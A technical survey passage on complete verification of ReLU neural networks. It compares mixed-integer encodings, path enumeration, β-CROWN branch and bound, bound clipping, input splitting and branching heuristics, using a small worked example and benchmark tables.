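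Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but by default it no longer repairs neurons one at a time (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). It adds up how far all the neurons are from satisfying their ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero, using partly random steps within the relaxed problem. It also runs bound propagation, by default with DeepPoly, on each new case that a split creates. An optional mode tightens the bounds and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi, because Gurobi does better on some problems and Marabou's own search does better on others.

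When Marabou proves a property, it can also produce a certificate that another program can check. The certificate is a tree of the cases Marabou considered, and each leaf contains a proof that the linear constraints of that case contradict one another. So although the input was a single formula, the proof is split into separate cases. Each case may still cover many activation patterns, which is why Marabou can check fewer cases than full enumeration would.

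### Longer formulas and fewer branches

A tighter encoding can reduce the number of branches, but it usually makes each linear program larger. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) start from the fact that the big-M encoding is as tight as possible for a ReLU with one input, but not for a neuron that adds up several.

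Their example is the neuron h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxed encoding allows 0.25 when z = 0.5. The output of this neuron can never exceed 0.5·x₂, so a tighter relaxation that included this bound would give 0 here. The big-M encoding, like the triangle, lacks this bound because it uses only the range of the weighted sum.

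There are two ways to get the tightest relaxation of a single neuron. The first gives each neuron its own copy of all its inputs, so a layer of 100 neurons with 784 inputs needs 78,500 continuous variables instead of 100. The second adds no variables but has one inequality for every subset of the inputs, or 2^n inequalities for n inputs. The big-M encoding contains only two of these, for the empty subset and the full one. Listing all 2^n is impractical, but Anderson and colleagues found a way to identify the most violated inequality in time proportional to n, so the solver can start with the big-M encoding and add inequalities as needed.

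They tested these encodings on two small digit classifiers with the same architecture, each with just under 700 ReLUs. Training had pushed many of the second network's weights towards zero, so 73 per cent of its ReLUs were stable on average, compared with 28 per cent in the first. Each network had 100 instances with a limit of 30 minutes. The times are averages that give less weight to extreme values.

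| Encoding | Ordinary network | Network with smaller weights |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Copies of the inputs | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Big-M with inequalities added as needed | 174 s | 9 s |

On the ordinary network, the big-M encoding timed out on 79 instances, while the encoding with copied inputs timed out on 19. On the other network, the encoding with copied inputs was slower than big-M, even though both encodings with the full relaxation are equally tight for a single neuron. The improvement came from adding precision without increasing the problem's size.

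*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) seeks a compromise between size and tightness by dividing each neuron's inputs into groups. The encoding treats the weighted sum of each group as if it were one input. A single group gives the big-M encoding, and one group per input gives the tightest relaxation of the neuron. Each group adds one variable, so the number of groups controls both the size and the tightness of the encoding. Grouping inputs with similar weights works best. If the weights are 1, 1, 100 and 100, for example, the two small ones should go together, because a large weight would dominate the sum of any group it shared with a small one.

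The best number of groups was usually small. When Tsay and colleagues verified a convolutional classifier of colour images, big-M solved 40 instances within an hour, while grouping solved 72 with two groups and 35 with four. On another colour-image network, where the task was to find the most damaging change to an image, big-M solved 62, two groups solved 69 and four groups solved 85, but performance fell from about seven groups onward. Fewer groups worked better on easy problems, which need few branches and benefit more from small linear programs. Over all the tests, grouping solved about 25 per cent more problems than big-M and was more than twice as fast on average.

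For the small network, whose hidden neurons have one input each, none of these encodings is tighter than big-M, so the solver still has to branch once.

### Listing the paths first

With exact merging, the solver must work out which patterns are infeasible, and it may have to repeat this work for every new property. *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (Böing, Howar and colleagues, 2022) instead translates the network into a program, uses symbolic execution to list its feasible paths, and stores the list. Each property is then checked on every stored path.

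One test network had 19 ReLUs, giving 524,288 conceivable paths. Listing the feasible paths by writing out every path and then testing each one hadn't finished after five days. The better method works layer by layer. It extends each feasible partial path with the possible phases of the next layer and immediately discards the combinations that no input can produce, which also rules out all their continuations. This took five hours, or 50 minutes when run in parallel.

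A second network, with 38 ReLUs, served to compare stored paths with a single merged formula. The times are for one property.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Listing the feasible paths, in parallel | 15 hours |
| Checking the property on the stored paths, in parallel | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| One formula, solved by MathSAT | 43 minutes |
| One formula, solved by Z3 | 5.9 days |

For a single property, the merged formula performed much better than enumeration with MathSAT and much worse with Z3. The two solvers differed by a factor of about 200 on the same formula, so the choice of solver mattered more here than the choice between merging and enumerating.

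Böing and colleagues argue that their approach is worthwhile when there are several properties to check. Checking each further property takes about 37.5 minutes less than with MathSAT, so the approach makes up for its 15 hours of preparation from the 24th property onwards, if the other properties take about as long as this one. The threshold may be higher. The server had 72 processors, and if the check used all of them while MathSAT used only one, then checking the stored paths took more processor time than MathSAT's entire proof. In that case, running MathSAT on many properties in parallel would be a better use of the machine.

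Böing and colleagues mention ACAS Xu as a case where one network has several properties, but according to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 competition had 186 ACAS Xu instances over 45 networks, or about four per network. Its sentence-classification benchmark, safeNLP, had 1,080 instances on a single network, but that network has 30 inputs and could have far too many paths to store. A stored list of paths is also poorly suited to properties that each concern a small region of the inputs, because the list has to cover all the regions in advance, while a solver working on one region finds many neurons stable there.

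The experiment covers only two networks and one property, which is too little to show how the method scales, and Böing and colleagues describe their implementation as very unoptimised. They report that only about 1 per cent of the conceivable patterns were feasible. That would be about 5,000 paths for 19 ReLUs but 2.7 billion for 38. No SMT solver could check that many in five and a half minutes, so the share must have been much lower in the larger network. Star-set tools have enumerated hundreds of thousands of paths through networks with 300 ReLUs in minutes. Much of the 15 hours may therefore come from using a general solver for each path, and a faster enumerator would lower the number of properties needed to break even.

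### Exact encodings in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers that use exact encodings now mostly combine them with bound propagation. According to the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses a mixed-integer encoding only for smaller networks. It first computes tight bounds for the hidden neurons with α-CROWN, then uses them as l and u in the encoding. Lossy merging thus supplies the bounds for exact merging, as it did in the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Vibecheck, which came second, also uses mixed-integer solving as one of its methods.

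Marabou came second in the 2023 competition and scored highest among tools that ran without a graphics processor, but it didn't take part in 2026. Its design is still in use. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, has the architecture of an SMT solver but uses bounds on the network to rule out cases. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, and *SART* (2026) aims to use fewer 0/1 variables in the mixed-integer encoding.

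A verifier can also split the problem before encoding any of it exactly. Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, begins with branch and bound and can pass individual subproblems to a mixed-integer solver. The earlier splits have already fixed some of the neurons, so the exact formula has to cover only the patterns that remain.

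## How do branch-and-bound verifiers mix splitting and merging?

Branch and bound starts with one merged description of all the activation patterns and splits it only where the merged bound is too loose. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, is built around this method. Its speed depends on how many splits it needs and how quickly it can bound each resulting subproblem.

### Bound, check, split, repeat

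*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The verifier first bounds the whole problem at once and stops if the bound proves the property. If not, the relaxation may produce an input that appears to violate the property, and the verifier runs the network on that input to check. If the input does violate the property, the search ends. If it doesn't, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem in two, with the neuron active in one part and inactive in the other. It then repeats the process on each part. The property is proved once every part has passed.

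A neuron with a fixed phase needs no relaxation, but the other unstable neurons stay relaxed, so a subproblem still merges all combinations of their phases. If U neurons are unstable at the start and a subproblem fixes s of them, it covers up to 2^(U − s) activation patterns. The verifier merges all the patterns when s = 0 and enumerates paths when s = U, because each subproblem then contains a single pattern.

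Suppose a network has 800 unstable neurons and every branch of the search ends after 20 splits. The proof then has about a million final subproblems, each covering up to 2^780 patterns. In practice, branches end at different depths, and fixing one neuron can tighten the bounds of others enough to stabilise them. Zhou and colleagues point out that each neuron a verifier stabilises this way halves the worst-case number of subproblems.

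For the small network, the first bound is 0.75, and the linear program reaches it at x = 0.5. The network's actual output there is 0.5, so this is a false alarm and the verifier has to split. (With a limit of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same input would be a real counterexample, and the search would end without a split.)

Suppose it splits on the first neuron. In the inactive part, h1 = 0, so y = −2·h2 is at most 0. In the active part, h1 = x, and the lower line for the second neuron gives

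y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5).

With slope α = 0.5, the right-hand side equals 0.5 for every x. Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the property. The proof uses two subproblems instead of three paths because the active part covers both phases of the second neuron.

The mixed-integer solver made the same split, but bound propagation doesn't need a solver. The verifier computes three bounds, counting the failed first attempt, so it saves no work over three stars on such a small network. It saves work when a single bound settles many patterns.

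### Why fixing the phase is not enough

Fixing a neuron's phase also restricts the input. For example, if the second neuron is inactive, x can't exceed 0.5. Ordinary bound propagation ignores this restriction. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Closing the Loop* that neuron splits may therefore fail to tighten the bounds.

In the small network, the output is y = x when the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. Over the whole interval [−1, 1], this gives a bound of 1, which is worse than the 0.5 the verifier had before fixing the second neuron. The impossible pattern, where y = 1 − 2x, again gives the false bound of 3. The verifier still can't prove the property after fixing every neuron.

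A linear program can include the inequality x ≤ 0.5 directly, and older branch-and-bound verifiers handled such restrictions this way. But they had to solve a linear program for every subproblem, and linear-program solvers are hard to run efficiently on graphics processors. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to include these restrictions in bound propagation.

In the subproblem where y = x, every permitted input satisfies 0.5 − x ≥ 0. Adding a non-negative multiple of this quantity can therefore only raise the right-hand side:

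y = x ≤ x + β(0.5 − x) = (1 − β)x + 0.5β, for any β ≥ 0.

The verifier can now drop the restriction and maximise the last expression over the whole interval [−1, 1]. The expression equals 1 − 0.5β at x = 1 and 1.5β − 1 at x = −1, and the bound is the larger of the two. With β = 0, the bound is 1, as before. With β = 1, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.5, which is exact. Raising β above 1 makes the bound worse again.

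The multiplier β penalizes inputs that break the restriction. At x = 1, which breaks it by 0.5, the added term lowers the expression by 0.5β. At permitted inputs the term is zero or positive, so the bound is valid for any β.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output as usual. When it reaches a split neuron with input a, it adjusts the coefficient of a. For an upper bound, it adds β to the coefficient if the neuron is active and subtracts β if it is inactive, then continues to the layer before. Each split neuron has its own multiplier β. For fixed multipliers, the work grows with network size as it does for CROWN.

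The verifier tunes the multipliers and slopes together by gradient descent, and can likewise stop at any time. Wang and colleagues prove that if the hidden neurons' bounds l and u are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the same bound as the linear program with the split constraints.

### Completeness

The multipliers also make the method complete. Once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron as active or inactive, β-CROWN with the best multipliers gives the exact maximum for that pattern. Without the multipliers, CROWN can't detect impossible patterns, so the branch-and-bound verifier that Xu and colleagues built on it needed a linear programming solver to guarantee an answer.

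For the impossible pattern in the small network, the two constraints are −x ≥ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. With multipliers β₁ and β₂, the bound becomes

y ≤ 1 − 2x − β₁x + β₂(x − 0.5).

Setting β₂ = β₁ + 2 cancels the terms in x and leaves y ≤ −0.5·β₁. Since β₁ can be arbitrarily large, the upper bound can fall without limit, which can only happen if no input satisfies both constraints. The verifier doesn't need to detect that the constraints conflict, because β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 2 already give y ≤ 0.

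A complete verifier that runs out of time can still give a useful answer. The finished and unfinished subproblems together always cover all the inputs, so the worst of their bounds is a valid bound for the whole problem. Each further split can tighten this bound, so a complete verifier stopped early works as an incomplete one whose precision depends on the time available.

### Thousands of subproblems at once

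All the subproblems use the same network and differ only in their fixed neurons, multipliers and slopes, so a graphics processor can bound a large batch of them with the same matrix operations.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three classifiers of small colour images, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The table gives averages for two of the networks. The first and third methods choose their splits by the same rule.

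| Network | Method | Time | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Linear programs | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Base | Xu and colleagues, no split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| Base | β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| Deep | Linear programs | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| Deep | Xu and colleagues, no split constraints | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 6 s | 205 | 0% |

On the Base network, the method with linear programs spent about 2.3 seconds on each branch, while β-CROWN processed more than 2,000 branches a second. The figures for the other two methods come from their developers, so hardware may explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of about 5,000 by itself.

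The value of the split constraints is clearer on the Deep network, where β-CROWN needed about a twelfth as many branches as the method of Xu and colleagues. On the Base network it explored more branches, but the averages include properties that timed out, and a faster verifier can explore more branches before the time limit.

β-CROWN also did well when stopped early, compared with methods that improve the merged description instead of splitting it. On a small convolutional digit classifier, PRIMA's joint relaxations verified 59.8 per cent of 1,000 images in an average of 42 seconds each. β-CROWN verified 72.7 per cent in an average of 7 seconds each, and attacks on the network showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2 per cent. Each β-CROWN subproblem is still subject to the convex relaxation barrier, but the verifier could process so many subproblems that this mattered less. On a residual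 network for colour images, both methods verified 24.8 per cent, which was also the upper limit, so splitting could not improve the result.

α,β-CROWN grew out of this work and won the competition in 2021. According to the team's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version still uses β-CROWN for its splits. It also adds cutting planes, which are further linear inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and it can split activation functions other than ReLU.

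### Refreshing the hidden bounds

The multipliers improve the bound on the output, but the triangles of the remaining unstable neurons still depend on l and u. β-CROWN can in principle tighten l and u too, but verifiers usually save time by keeping the values from the start of the search.

This can waste splits. Suppose the verifier splits the small network on its second neuron instead of its first. In the inactive part, y = h1, and the old upper line for the first neuron gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2. With the constraint x ≤ 0.5, the best possible bound is 0.75. In the active part, x is at least 0.5 and

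y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.5x,

which again gives 0.75. Neither part passes, so the verifier has to split both on the first neuron. It ends up with seven subproblems, including the original one and an impossible one.

Clip-and-Verify, the method that Zhou and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN, avoids the second round and needs only three subproblems instead of seven. It uses the split constraint to shrink the input box and recomputes the hidden neurons' bounds on the smaller box. In the inactive part, the box becomes [−1, 0.5], so the first neuron's input can't exceed 0.5. Its upper line drops to (x + 1)/3, and y is at most 0.5. In the active part, the box becomes [0.5, 1], where the first neuron is always active. The output is then 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5.

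With several inputs, the method shrinks the box one input at a time. To find the largest or smallest value an input can take, it sets the other inputs to whatever values in the box make the constraint easiest to satisfy. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the network

ReLU(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6) − ReLU(5x₁ − x₂ − 7),

where x₁ lies between −1 and 2, x₂ lies between −2 and 1, and the output must not be negative. If the first neuron is inactive, then x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Setting x₂ = 1 shows that x₁ is at most 1, and setting x₁ = −1 shows that x₂ is at least 5/7. On the smaller box, the upper bound on the second neuron's input drops from 5 to about −2.7. The second neuron is therefore inactive too, the output is 0, and the subproblem is finished.

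This version, called relaxed clipping, needs only a few arithmetic operations per input. But the new box still contains some inputs that break the constraint, such as (x₁, x₂) = (1, 5/7). Complete clipping keeps the same box and bounds each chosen hidden neuron directly under the constraint, which lowers the bound from −2.7 to its exact value of −3. It uses a multiplier to do this, as β-CROWN does for the output. With one constraint, the best multiplier is at one of a few points where the slope of the bound changes, so the method can find it by sorting those points. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time and may miss the best combination.

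The verifier can also split a neuron deep inside the network, where the neuron's input isn't a linear function of x. The method then uses the linear bounds it already has from bound propagation. For instance, if the neuron is inactive, its input is at most zero, so a linear lower bound on that input must also be at most zero, which constrains x.

On a benchmark of image classifiers with 100 classes, adding clipping to β-CROWN reduced the average number of subproblems per verified property from 1,536 to 153 and raised the share of properties verified from 59.5 to 63 per cent. The two subproblem averages cover slightly different sets of properties, since the version with clipping verified some that β-CROWN alone did not.

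Applying complete clipping to more neurons doesn't always help. On another image classifier, β-CROWN alone verified 84 properties in an average of 4.2 seconds, with 6,109 subproblems. Clipping the 20 most promising neurons in each layer verified 86 in about the same time, with 4,462 subproblems. Clipping every neuron reduced the subproblems to 1,882, but the average time almost doubled, to 8.2 seconds, and one property timed out.

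### Splitting the input instead

A verifier can also split the input box instead of splitting neurons. It typically halves the range of one input and bounds the network again on each half. More neurons are stable on a smaller box, so fewer activation patterns are possible, even though the verifier hasn't fixed any neuron's phase. Each half is still a box, so bound propagation needs no multipliers to enforce the split.

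For the small network, halving [−1, 1] gives [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. Splitting on the first neuron happens to give the same two parts, with the same bounds of 0 and 0.5. In general, the halfway point is unrelated to where a neuron switches.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five. For an image with 784 pixels, halving the range of one pixel usually changes the bounds very little, and halving every pixel's range once would give 2^784 boxes. Zhou and colleagues split inputs for the aircraft and control networks, and split neurons for the image classifiers.

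Clipping also works with input splits, using the linear bound on the output as the constraint. In the small network, slope α = 0 gives y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. This bound reaches 1 on the interval, so it proves the property only where 0.5x + 0.5 ≤ 0.6, that is, for x up to 0.2. The verifier can discard that part and keep [0.2, 1], where the first neuron is always active and slope 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5. This completes the proof without any splits. Slope 0.25 gives the best overall bound, but that bound is 0.75 for every x, so clipping with it would remove nothing.

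Zhou and colleagues report their largest reduction, 96 per cent, from input splitting on lsnc, a benchmark of control systems. The table gives total subproblems and total times for the three benchmarks on which they tested input splitting in detail. The nn4sys benchmark contains networks that replace parts of computer systems.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
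| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The number of subproblems is a poor guide to the time saved. On lsnc, the number of subproblems fell by 96 per cent, but the time fell by only 27 per cent. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80 per cent longer than no clipping, because each subproblem took much more work. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks.

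Complete clipping helped most on harder problems. For one network that controls a quadrotor drone, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, while complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. On a larger version of the problem, only complete clipping finished within the time limit.

### Cutting the input at an angle

Halving one input at a time has another weakness. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) demonstrates it with a network that, like the earlier x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), computes the maximum of two numbers. Both inputs are between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.

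The neuron switches phase on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Any box with a corner at (1, 1) contains inputs on both sides of this line, so the neuron remains unstable however often the verifier halves the box. For a square of side w in that corner, the upper bound on the output is 1 + w/2. This bound approaches 1 as w shrinks but never reaches it, so the verifier never finishes.

The example works only because the limit exactly equals the maximum. If the limit were 1.01, repeatedly halving both inputs would prove the property with 19 squares. But a single cut along the diagonal is enough for either limit, because the output is x₁ on one side and x₂ on the other, and neither can exceed 1.

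Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such oblique cuts. The resulting parts are no longer boxes, so DCut rotates the coordinates to make one axis perpendicular to the cut, then uses a linear program to find the range of each new coordinate. These programs involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so they are much smaller than a linear program for the whole network.

In the example, the rotated box is larger than the triangle it has to cover, and the bound on the output is still 1.5. But the neuron is either active on the whole box or inactive on the whole box. DCut records which, then repeats the analysis in the original coordinates, where the bound is now 1.

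For a neuron in the first layer, an oblique cut does the same as a case split. For a deeper neuron, DCut has only a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the neuron's input, so it may need three parts. The neuron is certainly active where the lower bound is positive, certainly inactive where the upper bound is negative, and of unknown phase in between. Hjort and Rezine don't guarantee that the procedure terminates, because termination depends on how tight the linear bounds are and which neurons it selects.

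On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, an older tool that halves one input at a time. The reduction in running time may be smaller, because each of DCut's oblique cuts requires solving linear programs and ReluVal's cuts don't.

### Splits in larger systems

The same loop works for problems in which a network runs more than once. Akinwande and colleagues verify neural network controllers together with the physical systems they steer, over several time steps. The equations of motion are often nonlinear, so they need a relaxation too. On each pass through the loop, the algorithm can either split a neuron in the controller or divide the range of a physical quantity such as position, which tightens the relaxation of the motion.

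Fukuda and colleagues compare two runs of one network on similar inputs to prove that its outputs can't differ by much. Their tool, SABRE, splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in the first run or the second. This directly tightens the bound on the difference, and SABRE solved more problems than tools that split individual neurons. However, knowing which run has the larger input doesn't fix the neuron's phase in either run. The ReLUs may still need relaxing even after every such split, so the method is incomplete.

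### Coarse sets first, exact sets later

Star-set tools combine splitting and merging in the opposite order. They start with an exact method that enumerates paths, then add merged sets so that they can use the exact method less often.

NNV turns to exact enumeration only when its lossy analyses fail on the whole problem, and it then has to follow every path. For the small network, the single star gives the bound 0.75, so NNV builds all three stars.

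nnenum can return to the coarse sets after a split. In the small network, it would cut the first star at x = 0 and then test each half with a merged set before cutting again. The left half gives y = 0. On the right half, y = x − 2·h2, and the triangle for the second neuron gives a maximum of 0.5. Both halves pass, so the tool never makes the second cut. These are the same two subproblems as in branch and bound, with star sets in place of backward propagation.

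This approach has done well on networks with few inputs. In competition results collected by Zhou and colleagues, nnenum solved 139 ACAS Xu instances, α,β-CROWN without clipping solved 138, and NNV solved 70. But on a benchmark of colour-image classifiers, nnenum solved 3 instances and β-CROWN solved 20. The results come from different years and machines, so small differences mean little. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ranked thirteen tools, placing NNV fifth and nnenum, which ran without a graphics processor, eleventh.

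## Which neurons should be split, and which left merged?

Symbolic execution starts with separate paths and merges selected states, while branch and bound starts with everything merged and splits selected neurons. The only way to learn exactly how much computation a merge or split will add or save is to finish the analysis both ways, so the tools rely on quick estimates. Query count estimation keeps two states separate if many later branches depend on the variables that differ between them. Similarly, most splitting rules separate a neuron's two phases if the bound on the output depends heavily on the difference between them, and leave the other neurons merged.

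A bad merge slows down later queries, while a bad split leaves two subproblems that are each about as hard as the original, so the verifier has to make the useful split twice. The small network shows this with the property y ≤ 0.6:

| Neuron split first | Treatment of the input range | Bound, inactive part | Bound, active part | Another split needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unchanged | 0 | 0.5 | No |
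| Second | Unchanged, split constraint ignored | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Second | Constraint enforced by β, old hidden bounds | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Second | Tightened, hidden bounds recomputed | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

As the last row shows, better bounding can make up for a poor choice.

According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022), an ideal splitting rule would minimise total bounding time. Strong branching approximates this directly by trying every possible split and bounding both parts. With 800 unstable neurons, choosing a single split would take 1,600 trial bounds.

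### Estimating the improvement

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced BaBSR, which replaces the trials with a formula. The formula estimates how much the output bound would change if a neuron no longer needed relaxing and the rest of the calculation stayed the same. One backward pass through the network is enough to estimate this for every unstable neuron.

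The formula uses lower lines parallel to the upper ones. In the small network their slopes are 0.5 and 0.25, so

y ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − 2·(0.25x − 0.125) = 0.5 + 0.25.

The first neuron contributes the constant 0.5 and the second contributes 0.25. Splitting the first neuron removes its constant in both parts. Splitting the second changes its constant to 0 in the inactive part and to 1 in the active part, where the neuron contributes −2(x − 0.5). BaBSR scores each neuron by the absolute value of the less favourable of its two changes, which gives 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second. It therefore picks the second neuron, which is the wrong choice here, because the score ignores that the change from 0.25 to 1 is for the worse and leaves out the accompanying change in slope.

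The score is more useful on real networks, though it has known weaknesses. Bunel and colleagues found that BaBSR clearly beat a mixed-integer solver on easy properties of a small digit classifier but fell slightly behind on the hardest ones. They suspect the estimates become unreliable after many splits. BaBSR also did badly on networks whose neurons are strongly correlated, because splitting one neuron changes the bounds of many others.

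When all the scores are close to zero, verifiers usually switch to a backup score based on the height of the gap in each neuron's relaxation. This simple addition can help as much as a more precise formula. In an experiment in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), BaBSR verified 45.6 per cent of the properties of one ReLU network and a more precise score verified 46.0 per cent. With the backup score added, both verified 46.2 per cent.

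### Testing a shortlist

Filtered smart branching (FSB) combines a formula with a few real trials. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. They first changed one operation in BaBSR's formula to favour splits that improve both parts. In the small network, the revised scores are 0.5 for the first neuron and 0.25 for the second, so the order is now right.

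FSB then shortlists the neuron in each layer with the best revised score and the one with the best backup score. It tries each of these splits, bounds both parts with fast backward propagation, and picks the neuron whose worse part has the best bound. In the small network, the first neuron ranks best on both scores, so it is the only candidate. If FSB also tested the second neuron, the worse parts would have bounds of 0.75 and 3, which again favours the first neuron.

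De Palma and colleagues compared four rules with the same bounding method and hardware. They used the three colour-image classifiers that Wang and colleagues later used to test β-CROWN. The learned rule is a graph neural network trained to imitate strong branching. The table gives average times and numbers of subproblems.

| Rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 s, 146,700 | 524 s, 67,496 | 234 s, 15,443 |
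| BaBSR with the revised score | 704 s, 125,989 | 300 s, 38,477 | 256 s, 13,573 |
| Learned rule | 634 s, 92,904 | 275 s, 25,337 | 88 s, 3,959 |
| FSB | 546 s, 85,434 | 247 s, 20,324 | 32 s, 1,702 |

FSB chose better splits, and its trials took a negligible share of the running time. On the Deep network, the revised score by itself reduced the number of subproblems but increased the running time, because it tended to split neurons in earlier layers and the verifier then had to recompute the bounds of more neurons after each split. Akinwande and colleagues report that a version of FSB with a short candidate list is now the default in α,β-CROWN.

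### Learning from the search itself

Marabou 2.0 splits on the neuron with the highest pseudo-impact, a score described in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022). To compute it, Marabou guesses a phase for every neuron and finds the point in the relaxed problem where the neurons' total error under that guess is smallest. It then flips the guess for one random neuron, solves again, and records how much the total error changes. A neuron's pseudo-impact is a moving average of the sizes of these changes, updated as Marabou runs and weighted toward recent ones.

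Suppose Marabou looks for an input of the small network with y ≥ 0.6. The smallest total error is 0.1 if the first neuron's guess is active and 0.6 if it is inactive, whatever the guess for the second neuron. Flipping the first guess changes the total by 0.5 and flipping the second changes nothing, so Marabou would use pseudo-impact to pick the first neuron. (Marabou's bound reasoning would settle this query before any split.) The pseudo-impact averages are unreliable at the start of a search, so Marabou uses a fixed order for the first few levels.

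Swisa and Katz go further by carrying experience over from one query to the next. Their reinforcement-learning agent, presented in December 2025, takes as input the neurons' bounds, their scores under existing rules and the state of the search, then chooses a neuron to split and the phase to explore first. Once the verifier has finished the resulting subtree, the agent receives a penalty equal to the number of splits in it divided by the largest number possible. With 50 undecided neurons, even a subtree of a million splits gives a penalty of only about a billionth, so this signal probably gives little guidance near the top of a large tree. The agent also had help from existing rules, which it learned to imitate before exploring on its own.

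They trained one agent for the standard safety properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and another for robustness queries on one of those networks. Training each agent used about 5 per cent of the queries and took around two hours. All the rules shared the same first three splits. On the remaining 170 safety queries, the agent averaged 693 seconds, with timeouts counted as an hour, and timed out on 23. The best fixed rule, which prefers neurons whose bounds are balanced around zero, averaged 771 seconds and timed out on 27. On 2,970 robustness queries, the agent's average was about 6 per cent lower.

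The total time saved was larger than the training time in both cases, roughly 4 hours on the safety queries and 17 on the robustness queries. But the agent needed slightly more solver iterations than the best fixed rule, so by that measure its advantage didn't come from searching less.

### Splitting where the false alarm arises

When a bound fails at an input that turns out to be a false alarm, the verifier can split the neuron most responsible, as Li and colleagues proposed in March 2026. They score each neuron by multiplying the gap between its upper line and its true output at that input by the size of its coefficient in the output bound. A neuron scores zero if the bound uses its lower line, because the verifier can already improve that line by adjusting the slope α.

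For the small network, the linear program finds the point x = 0.5, where the first neuron scores 0.25 and the second scores 0, which is the right order. But to avoid solving linear programs, the method uses the corner of the input box where the linear output bound is worst. With a single input, every corner puts each neuron at an end of its interval, where the upper line touches the ReLU, so both neurons score 0 and the rule can't rank them. This is less of a problem with many inputs, because the worst corner for the output seldom puts every neuron at an end of its interval.

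Li and colleagues added the rule to α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB. The table gives the mean branch counts and times.

| Network | BaBSR | False-alarm rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699, 9.8 s | 8, 7.1 s | 6, 10.3 s |
| Wide | 33,533, 25.2 s | 52,884, 30.9 s | 19,768, 19.6 s |
| Base | 63,474, 40.7 s | 48,757, 29.4 s | 34,936, 26.1 s |
| Digit classifier | 911, 8.5 s | 996, 9.6 s | 651, 8.4 s |

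A few difficult properties account for nearly all of the reduction from 1,699 branches to 8, since the median on the Deep network was 1 for BaBSR and 0 for the new rule. On the Wide network, the new rule needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83 per cent of properties, but its mean was higher because it needed far more on a few. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and had the lowest mean time on three.

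The ablations are stronger evidence for the ideas behind the score. When Li and colleagues included the errors of the adjustable lower lines, the mean number of branches on the Base network rose from 578 to 43,855, counting only properties that both versions solved. Measuring the gaps at the centre of the input box instead of at the false alarm raised the mean on the Wide network by about half.

### Looking two splits ahead

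FSB tries one split at a time, but a split may help only after a further one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates two levels of splits for each of 10 to 15 candidate neurons. After the trial split, the verifier uses a faster rule to pick a second neuron and splits on it. It combines the results into a score for the original candidate and undoes the simulation, though Marabou can also keep some of the bounds it finds. Because this is slow, both tools use lookahead only near the top of the tree, where a bad split affects the most subproblems.

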